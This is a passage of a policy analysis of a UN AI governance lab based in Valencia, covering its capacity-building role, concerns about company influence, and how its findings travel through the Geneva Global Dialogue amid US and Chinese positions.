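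Workshops can't show how common a problem is. People who travel to Valencia for two days to discuss AI governance probably care about it more than most, and their employers are more likely to have done work on it. A survey can compare sectors and regions, and a team can repeat it every year. It can also help the Lab decide which companies to invite. For example, about a quarter of energy companies report an AI strategy, but only 2–3% report following a framework. The Lab might learn more from two energy companies than from another telecommunications company with a well-known ethics programme.

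Neither method would show whether the retailer's recruiters catch wrong rankings. Someone has to examine the company's records to find that out, and the Lab can't demand those records.

### What a government with few specialists needs

The shortage of skills in government is well known. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account of the Geneva meeting by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting among the things developing countries need help with. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, told the meeting that the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed AI divides.

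A health ministry with two AI specialists might want software to decide which patients doctors see first. It would need help drafting rules, buying the software, testing it and dealing with failures.

**Drafting** largely means choosing a few duties that somebody can enforce. If the ministry copied the EU's rules for high-risk systems, suppliers would send it technical files that nobody had time to read. Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) report in *From dialogue to delivery* that when the OECD discussed its AI policy toolkit with Southeast Asian officials in Bangkok, the officials wanted not only to find gaps in their rules but also to know what to do first, in what order to do the rest, and how to coordinate ministries. A map of the world's AI rules, like the one in the Lab's white paper, would answer only some of these questions.

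Procurement rules are probably the fastest way to get results, because a ministry can often put conditions in a contract without waiting for a new law. It could ask for access to logs, a warning before each model update, notice of failures in other countries, and limits on how the supplier reuses patient data. A large supplier might refuse a small country, but refusing would be harder if ten countries used the same clauses. The Lab could draft these shared clauses well, since it studies both national rules and company practice, and the work would not need a large team.

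**Evaluation skills** are harder to provide from Valencia. The ministry needs someone who can read the supplier's results and try the software on local cases, though it doesn't have to test the most advanced models. Foreign tests may not be enough, because models are less safe in languages with little digital text. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that speakers repeated this warning at a meeting in Geneva on 8 July. The ministry could run a trial in the local language before it signs the contract. The Lab could explain how to set one up, but it isn't known to have engineers to send.

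**Incident handling** requires someone hospitals can call, an official with the power to suspend the software, and a way to get the logs from the supplier. If a patient's family sues, judges need to understand the evidence, and participants at the 8 July meeting asked for training for courts as well. A fairly inexpensive rehearsal would show whether these arrangements work. The ministry could pretend on a Friday evening that the software had started ranking emergencies last, and time how long it takes to switch the software off.

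UN ODET has named no country programme in its launch release or on its news page. The Lab may have advised officials informally. With so few staff, it could work closely with perhaps only two or three countries at a time, so written guidance that many countries can use is more realistic.

### UN help for countries outside the Lab

Other parts of the UN do more than the Lab for individual countries, and people can easily mistake their work for the Lab's. ODET itself announced on 3 July 2026 that it would work with the African Telecommunications Union on AI skills and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). The announcement does not mention the Lab.

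The Secretary-General has called for a global fund to help developing countries build AI capacity, and has published a report on voluntary ways to pay for such work. UN ODET lists background papers for the report, which cover funding announcements between 2020 and 2025 and existing financing schemes that poorer countries could adapt. A fund could spend far more on computing power and training than the Lab receives in its grant from Spain, if governments or companies contributed to it.

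The UN also supports a network of centres for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity, similar to the one the Advisory Body recommended in 2024. It had 14 member countries at the time of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Vietnam, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By July, more than 20 countries had agreed to contribute, Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). UNESCO says that more than 70 countries are carrying out its recommendation on AI ethics, and that Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana drew on it for their national strategies.

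The United Nations also separated the subjects at the Global Dialogue, where Gill presented the Lab's findings in the session on safety and interoperability, and another discussion covered capacity gaps, open-source software and high-performance computing. The two subjects overlap in practice. The co-chairs concluded that countries need capacity and "not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. For example, a ministry with free computing power but nobody to write the contract would still struggle to buy safe software.

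### The concern about company influence

The Lab needs companies because they know how their systems work and where their procedures fail. Taking part also gives companies a chance to shape the Lab's conclusions. There is no public evidence that companies have steered the Lab's work, but without a list of participants, outsiders can't check.

AfICTA, an African technology-industry alliance, argues that public-private partnerships should be central to efforts to spread AI, because business brings expertise, infrastructure and investment. This is reasonable for countries whose governments have few engineers. But Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI development.

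Even without lobbying, large companies may get their own procedures accepted as normal practice, because they can spare people for a two-day workshop and small companies often can't. A start-up would then have to follow a process designed for a company with a compliance department. Start-ups are also in a poor position to object. Participants at the 8 July meeting pointed out that many start-ups rely on the biggest technology companies for models, computing power, data and platforms.

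At the same meeting, those big companies were encouraged to share tools and expertise with smaller ones and to mentor them. UNESCO's Lidia Brito makes a similar appeal in the foreword to the disclosure study. Such help is valuable but not neutral. If a supplier taught a health ministry how to evaluate software, the ministry would probably learn the tests that the supplier's own product passes.

The safeguards that people have proposed vary a lot in how much they ask of the Lab:

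- **Openness about participants and their influence.** At the 8 July meeting, participants wanted clearer selection criteria for UN consultations and more openness about how people's contributions shape the results. The Lab could do this at almost no cost by publishing the organisations it consulted, how it chose them, and what it changed after their comments. It could still keep confidential who said what.
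- **Independent tests.** Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* proposes that people outside the private sector define and assess AI evaluations, standards and risk thresholds. The initiative's own members include large technology companies, which makes the proposal more notable. The Lab could follow it by asking companies for facts but leaving the judgement of what is good enough to others.
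- **Outside verification.** Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the Geneva session and heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies founded, said that "disclosure alone isn't enough" without third-party evaluation. Her organisation has announced a public platform where organisations can report their progress on responsible AI, which will need the same checks.
- **Compulsory disclosure.** UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests that once there are shared standards for disclosing AI systems, reporting could go from voluntary to mandatory, with someone to oversee compliance. This would also make surveys like UNESCO's much more informative, because a blank answer would itself break a rule. But only governments can impose it.

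The Lab should start by publishing the list of organisations. If most of them turned out to be large AI developers, readers could take that into account, and the Lab would know whom to invite next time.

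## Getting the Lab's findings taken up by the UN and the large AI powers

A Lab paper has no guaranteed route to a UN decision. At the Geneva session on interoperability, only Gill mentioned the Lab, and only once. The United States rejects international governance of AI. China supports the UN's work but is also building its own organisation. The Lab's findings probably have the best chance of being taken up by individual governments that want practical help and don't need to wait for the United States or China.

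### From a workshop to a decision

| Step | Who decides | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | ODET, which chooses the guests | The views of people who weren't invited or couldn't travel |
| Paper | The Lab and ODET | Disagreements among the experts, and findings that would embarrass a member state |
| Global Dialogue | Two ambassadors as co-chairs, with a UN secretariat | Detail, because each speaker has only a few minutes |
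| Co-chairs' summary | The same two ambassadors | The origin of an idea, and points that only a few speakers raised |
| General Assembly resolution | The member states | Anything that a large group of states opposes |
| National action | Each government | Compatibility, if every country adapts the idea in its own way |

The Scientific Panel has an easier path than the Lab. It must present its findings at every Dialogue, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. No such rule is known for the Lab. Gill can give the Lab some of his speaking time, as he did in Geneva, but a different head of ODET might not.

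The Dialogue can't adopt a Lab proposal. The United Nations describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, and *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls it a "non-negotiating format". Even if every delegation liked a paper, no government would have agreed to anything. According to the United Nations, the discussions are meant to produce "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs to consider in their summary.

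For the General Assembly to act, a member state would have to propose a draft resolution and win enough support from the others. Spain and Costa Rica, which steered resolution 79/325, would be natural sponsors. The resolution might invite governments to try a common incident form, but it would only be a recommendation. The Lab's reports could therefore feed into Assembly decisions, as the Spanish government says they will, but the government's statement leaves out most of the steps involved.

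The national route is shorter, because a ministry that likes a Lab template can copy it without asking anyone. But the ministry first has to find the template among the UN's many publications. UNESCO's Mariya Gabriel told the closing plenary in Geneva that a UN inventory of its AI work contained 498 research products, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript. Only 87 of the 623 initiatives in the inventory involved more than one UN body.

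### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, combined national statements in plenary with four thematic discussions and a closing session. Sources differ on how many people took part. CADE gives the co-chairs' figure of more than 3,000 participants, and says that over 1,000 organisations from outside government took part. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 2,200. The figures may count different things, such as registrations and people who came in person.

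Six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This matters for the Lab because governments are the ones who would have to use its work. A paper that explains how to make rules compatible will interest them more if it also lets them do the work with fewer staff.

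Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January that the first Dialogue must not become two days of scripted national statements. It was only slightly better than that. In the first panel on interoperability, each speaker had three minutes per question. Governments and other participants then took turns at the lectern, and the organisers switched off the microphone when each speaker's time was up. According to the UN transcript, the representative of the Universal Postal Union was cut off while describing what the organisation had done. At the end, participants wrote their top priority on a Post-it note and handed it in at the door.

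Botswana, Togo, Iran and Bulgaria were on the speakers' list but had nobody in the room when the chairs called them. Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI at an Indian Institute of Technology could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out the centre's proposal for structured incident reporting. Complaints about visas came up in more than one discussion. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, told the closing plenary that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to attend, but she gave no source for the figure.

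#### What became of the Lab's findings

Gill was the one speaker who named the Lab in the interoperability session, which lasted nearly three hours. He credited it only with the evidence for a shift to continuous oversight, and did not say that his proposal to link countries' regulatory sandboxes came from Valencia.

The transcripts show how quickly the detail disappeared after that. At the end of the session, Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora listed ten key points. Several matched Gill's presentation, including adaptive governance, the costs of fragmentation and cross-border sandboxes. That afternoon she had two minutes to report to the plenary and made six points. She kept adaptive governance and sandboxes but left out the costs of fragmentation, and she did not mention the Lab in either list.

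The co-chairs of the whole Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
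- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and make existing initiatives fit together better.

Interoperability, the Lab's first subject, appears only as an adjective in the fourth point. Neither the UN Innovation Network's abstract of the summary nor CADE's report on it mentions the Lab, so any credit to the Lab would have to be in the body of the summary.

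The similar wording is not evidence of the Lab's influence. The Scientific Panel had also called for looking at whole systems. Latvia already uses sandboxes for high-risk AI, and Chile's science minister proposed an international network of them in the afternoon. Ministers usually bring prepared statements, so Chile probably had the idea before Gill spoke. The transcripts show only that the Lab's work supported one sentence in an influential official's talk.

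According to the Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". These differences cover nearly everything governments would have to settle in an agreement.

### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

In the UN programme, "Dialogue of Dialogues" was the title of the 90-minute closing session, meant to draw together the main messages of the two days. Chatham House instead describes the "Dialogue of Dialogues" as a proposal that came out of the summit, under which the UN would connect existing AI governance initiatives so that small coalitions could make progress and others could join or borrow their results.

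The transcript fits the modest version better. Nobody on the closing panel proposed a body or a procedure with that name. Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, came closest when he said that the UN could be "a reference point and a gathering" for processes such as the G7 and G20. He also admitted that a lot was going on inside the UN system and that it had to be made coherent first.

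Chatham House writes that the summit "built on" the work of the Scientific Panel and the Lab by proposing this approach. This is the most generous published account of the Lab's influence, but the title was already in the programme, so it can't have come out of the discussions in Geneva. Chatham House also compares the approach to the UN's climate panel, its civil aviation agency and the World Health Organization, which are very different models. For example, the climate panel assesses evidence, while the aviation agency sets standards that states are expected to follow.

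Still, the idea is sensible and would suit the Lab. Someone has to know what the G7, the OECD, the African Union and ASEAN are each doing before the UN can connect them, and the Lab exists to make this sort of comparison. There was demand for it in Geneva, where Rebecca Finlay said that the foundation for a shared minimum standard largely existed already and that governments needed to consolidate it. Finlay (2026) made a similar argument in September in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*. ODET has a "Partnerships Hub" for coalitions that want to work together, but listing partnerships on a web page is much easier than reaching an agreement between them.

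### The United States and Pax Silica

The American objection is partly about sovereignty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the country voted against the list of members for the Scientific Panel, which it considered an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, and Paraguay was the only other country to vote against it.

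The United States attended the Dialogue, which the Assembly had created by consensus, but sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, while many other countries sent ministers. Strickland argued that people will benefit from AI only if they adopt it widely, and that companies are closely familiar with where the technology is heading while government is not. Strickland therefore called voluntary cooperation between the two "the only AI security approach agile enough to meet challenges as they arise". The speech did not attack the UN or propose anything for it to do, but offered other countries American technology and bilateral diplomacy.

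US domestic policy follows the same reasoning. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the federal government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues explain. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

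The argument about knowledge is the strongest part of this position. The Scientific Panel also found that developers know more than governments, but it treats this as a problem. If governments are badly informed, that is at least as good a reason to inform them as to leave the matter to companies.

The argument about central control hardly applies to the Lab. An American administration could accept a shared glossary or an optional incident form without giving up any authority, although it might refuse just because the UN had written it. Even without federal support, California and New York could adopt a common format for incident reports, as long as Congress doesn't override their laws. American companies are more interested than their government. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned the closing plenary against a patchwork of rules that nobody can navigate.

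The State Department launched **Pax Silica** in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, rare earths and other things that AI depends on. Some accounts describe it as the American alternative to the UN, but it does a different job. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten members joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, which brought the total to 24. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

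Pax Silica deals mainly with who makes and ships the hardware, and covers little of what an AI developer must report when something goes wrong. Countries can take part in both Pax Silica and the UN's work. El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica, whose minister co-chaired the session on interoperability, both joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting.

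The United States has more money to offer. The State Department expects to fund three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system for tracking shipments through Panama's ports. The largest possible award is nearly fifteen times Spain's whole contribution to ODET. A small foreign ministry with only one official working on AI may well send that person to the meeting that offers funding.

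### China and its World AI Cooperation Organization

China is much friendlier to the UN. It belongs to the UN-supported network of centres for AI capacity, and it joined the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) covered the Dialogue warmly, which is a fair sign that the government approves, since Xinhua is a state news agency. The headline goes further than the co-chairs, who recorded areas of convergence but did not issue a joint call for a new system.

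Meanwhile, China is building the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, whose leaders' meeting the United States skipped. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue. WAICO's headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present the organization as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency published an action plan for cooperation on AI in areas including computing, open technology and security governance.

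China has good reasons to want to work through both the UN and WAICO. At the UN, every country has one vote, and many developing countries share China's emphasis on access to technology. In WAICO, China can set the agenda and offer computing power and expertise that the UN doesn't have. The two needn't conflict. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in Shanghai that July.

China's support is useful to the Lab but limited. Chinese officials may be more willing than American ones to explain their rules for a UN comparison. But if WAICO develops its own definitions and tests, the Lab will have another set to compare. Work on separate tests may already be starting. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models. That could help countries without laboratories, or it could produce a second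 set of tests beside those of the Western safety institutes, depending on whether the two groups recognise each other's results. There is no sign of that recognition yet.

### Is the Dialogue worth having without their commitment?

Chatham House accepts that the UN can't bind the United States or China, but thinks the effort is worthwhile because other countries can work together. Some could pool computing power, as the EU plans to do. Others could agree on standards for a narrow problem, such as watermarking AI-generated images or detecting deepfakes. A developer in a poorer country could then prove once that its product meets several countries' rules, without paying for several certificates. Chatham House calls such arrangements "translation keys" between regulatory systems.

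These countries build few of the models they want to govern, so a coalition of them would mostly be making rules for foreign products. Bogantes Zamora said in Geneva that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

Countries regularly make rules for foreign products, as the EU does with its AI Act, and small countries can gain leverage by acting together. Some governments seem ready to try. Thailand's digital minister offered the country as a place to test global principles, and Zimbabwe's asked for an "interoperability by default" pledge. Either country would be a good partner for a Lab pilot and could join one without American or Chinese permission.

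The Center on International Cooperation has been more ambitious for the UN. In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij proposed a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes for governments to negotiate across two Dialogues. One annex would set minimum standards for documentation and disclosure, provide templates for countries to recognise each other's rules, and create a UN platform to help countries use them. This annex is close to a formal version of the Lab's programme. But the proposal relies on governments negotiating at the Dialogues, which are not a negotiating forum and have no new money from the UN's regular budget.

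By the autumn the Center on International Cooperation had shifted its emphasis somewhat. Its paper *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's strength is bringing every country together on formally equal terms. This also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. The centre hopes for progress in the months between the sessions, when diplomats can work on the points where the co-chairs found agreement. It singles out child protection as a recurring theme.

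Chatham House and the centre disagree more about whom to wait for than about whether the UN is useful. Small coalitions can move quickly but may leave out the countries that most need help. A universal agreement would include them, but the United States could greatly weaken it if the co-chairs insist on consensus. For a glossary or an incident form, starting with a small coalition seems better because other countries can easily join later.

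On EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns raise a more basic doubt. They write that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and ask what the participants agree on. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and no mention of human rights in those of Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. The three lawyers conclude that human rights divide the participants, who are more likely to find common ground on access to technology and each country's ability to set conditions for that access.

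This is a useful warning, but the split is less clear than the group statements suggest. Brazil, India and Indonesia all belong to the Group of 77, and all three called for respect for human rights in their own statements. A bloc of more than 130 countries tends to leave out of its joint statements whatever any member dislikes. Japan's omission is also weak evidence, since a short speech can't cover everything.

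The division could still cause trouble for the Lab over a shared incident form. Some governments might refuse a form that included a box for harm to fundamental rights, which the European code of practice covers. If the Lab left the box out, the EU would need its own annex, and human rights groups would reasonably complain that the UN had dropped the subject to get a deal.

Pakistan's delegate raised a related fear, that through interoperability "the rules of a few become binding on the many". Brazil insisted that states have the right to adopt their own rules. So the Lab also has to persuade countries outside the two AI powers, and it can't assume they will accept a European template just because it is the most detailed one available.

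Chatham House has the better argument for the kind of work the Lab does. Forms, definitions and contract terms are worth having even if only thirty countries use them. The argument is much weaker for the dangers of the most advanced models. Countries that don't host the developers can demand tests before a product is sold to them, but they can do little about a model that a company uses only internally. Addressing that requires the cooperation of the US and Chinese governments. People at a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe were similarly divided. Several saw Geneva as partial progress, while others found it abstract and the way forward unclear.

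### A new Secretary-General and the second Dialogue

Guterres steps down at the end of 2026 after ten years as Secretary-General, and his successor takes over in January 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives that Guterres announced in Geneva and that his successor will have to carry on. The list includes a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI and a scheme for environmental transparency, but not the Lab.

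Chatham House points out that the new Secretary-General can't abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less attention. The Lab is less protected because it is a unit inside ODET with no known resolution of its own. The UN leadership could give it a different task or let it lapse when the Spanish money runs out. New Secretaries-General also tend to choose their own senior officials. If Gill left, the Lab would lose the person who announced it, promoted it and spoke for it in Geneva, though a successor who liked the idea could do more for it than Gill has.

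The second Dialogue, in May 2027, will have a harder task than the first. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as its co-chairs. They must hold consultations for governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. This is the first time in the process that governments must agree on something in writing, so it is the Lab's best opportunity to get an idea into a UN text.

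The choice of co-chairs may help the Lab. South Korea has a large AI industry and its own AI law, while Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and would benefit from ready-made rules it can adopt. But the co-chairs will hear from many others. Civil-society coalitions published their recommendations for the second session within three weeks of the first, in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), and the Scientific Panel will have a full report to present.

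The Dialogue may not have a third session. Participants in the July meeting noted that it has a mandate to meet only once more, whereas the Panel's mandate runs for three years. The General Assembly could extend the Dialogue's mandate, and the review of the Compact would be a natural time to do so. If it doesn't, the Lab will lose the only UN meeting for which it is known to have written papers.

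A proposal from the May 2026 workshops would not reach the review of the Compact for sixteen months. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, told the closing plenary that AI was now changing every quarter and would soon change every month. "If the governance continues to work on a yearly basis, there's a problem," he said. The Lab can't speed up the General Assembly, but it could publish its comparison now and send it to the two new co-chairs in time for them to use it in their consultations.
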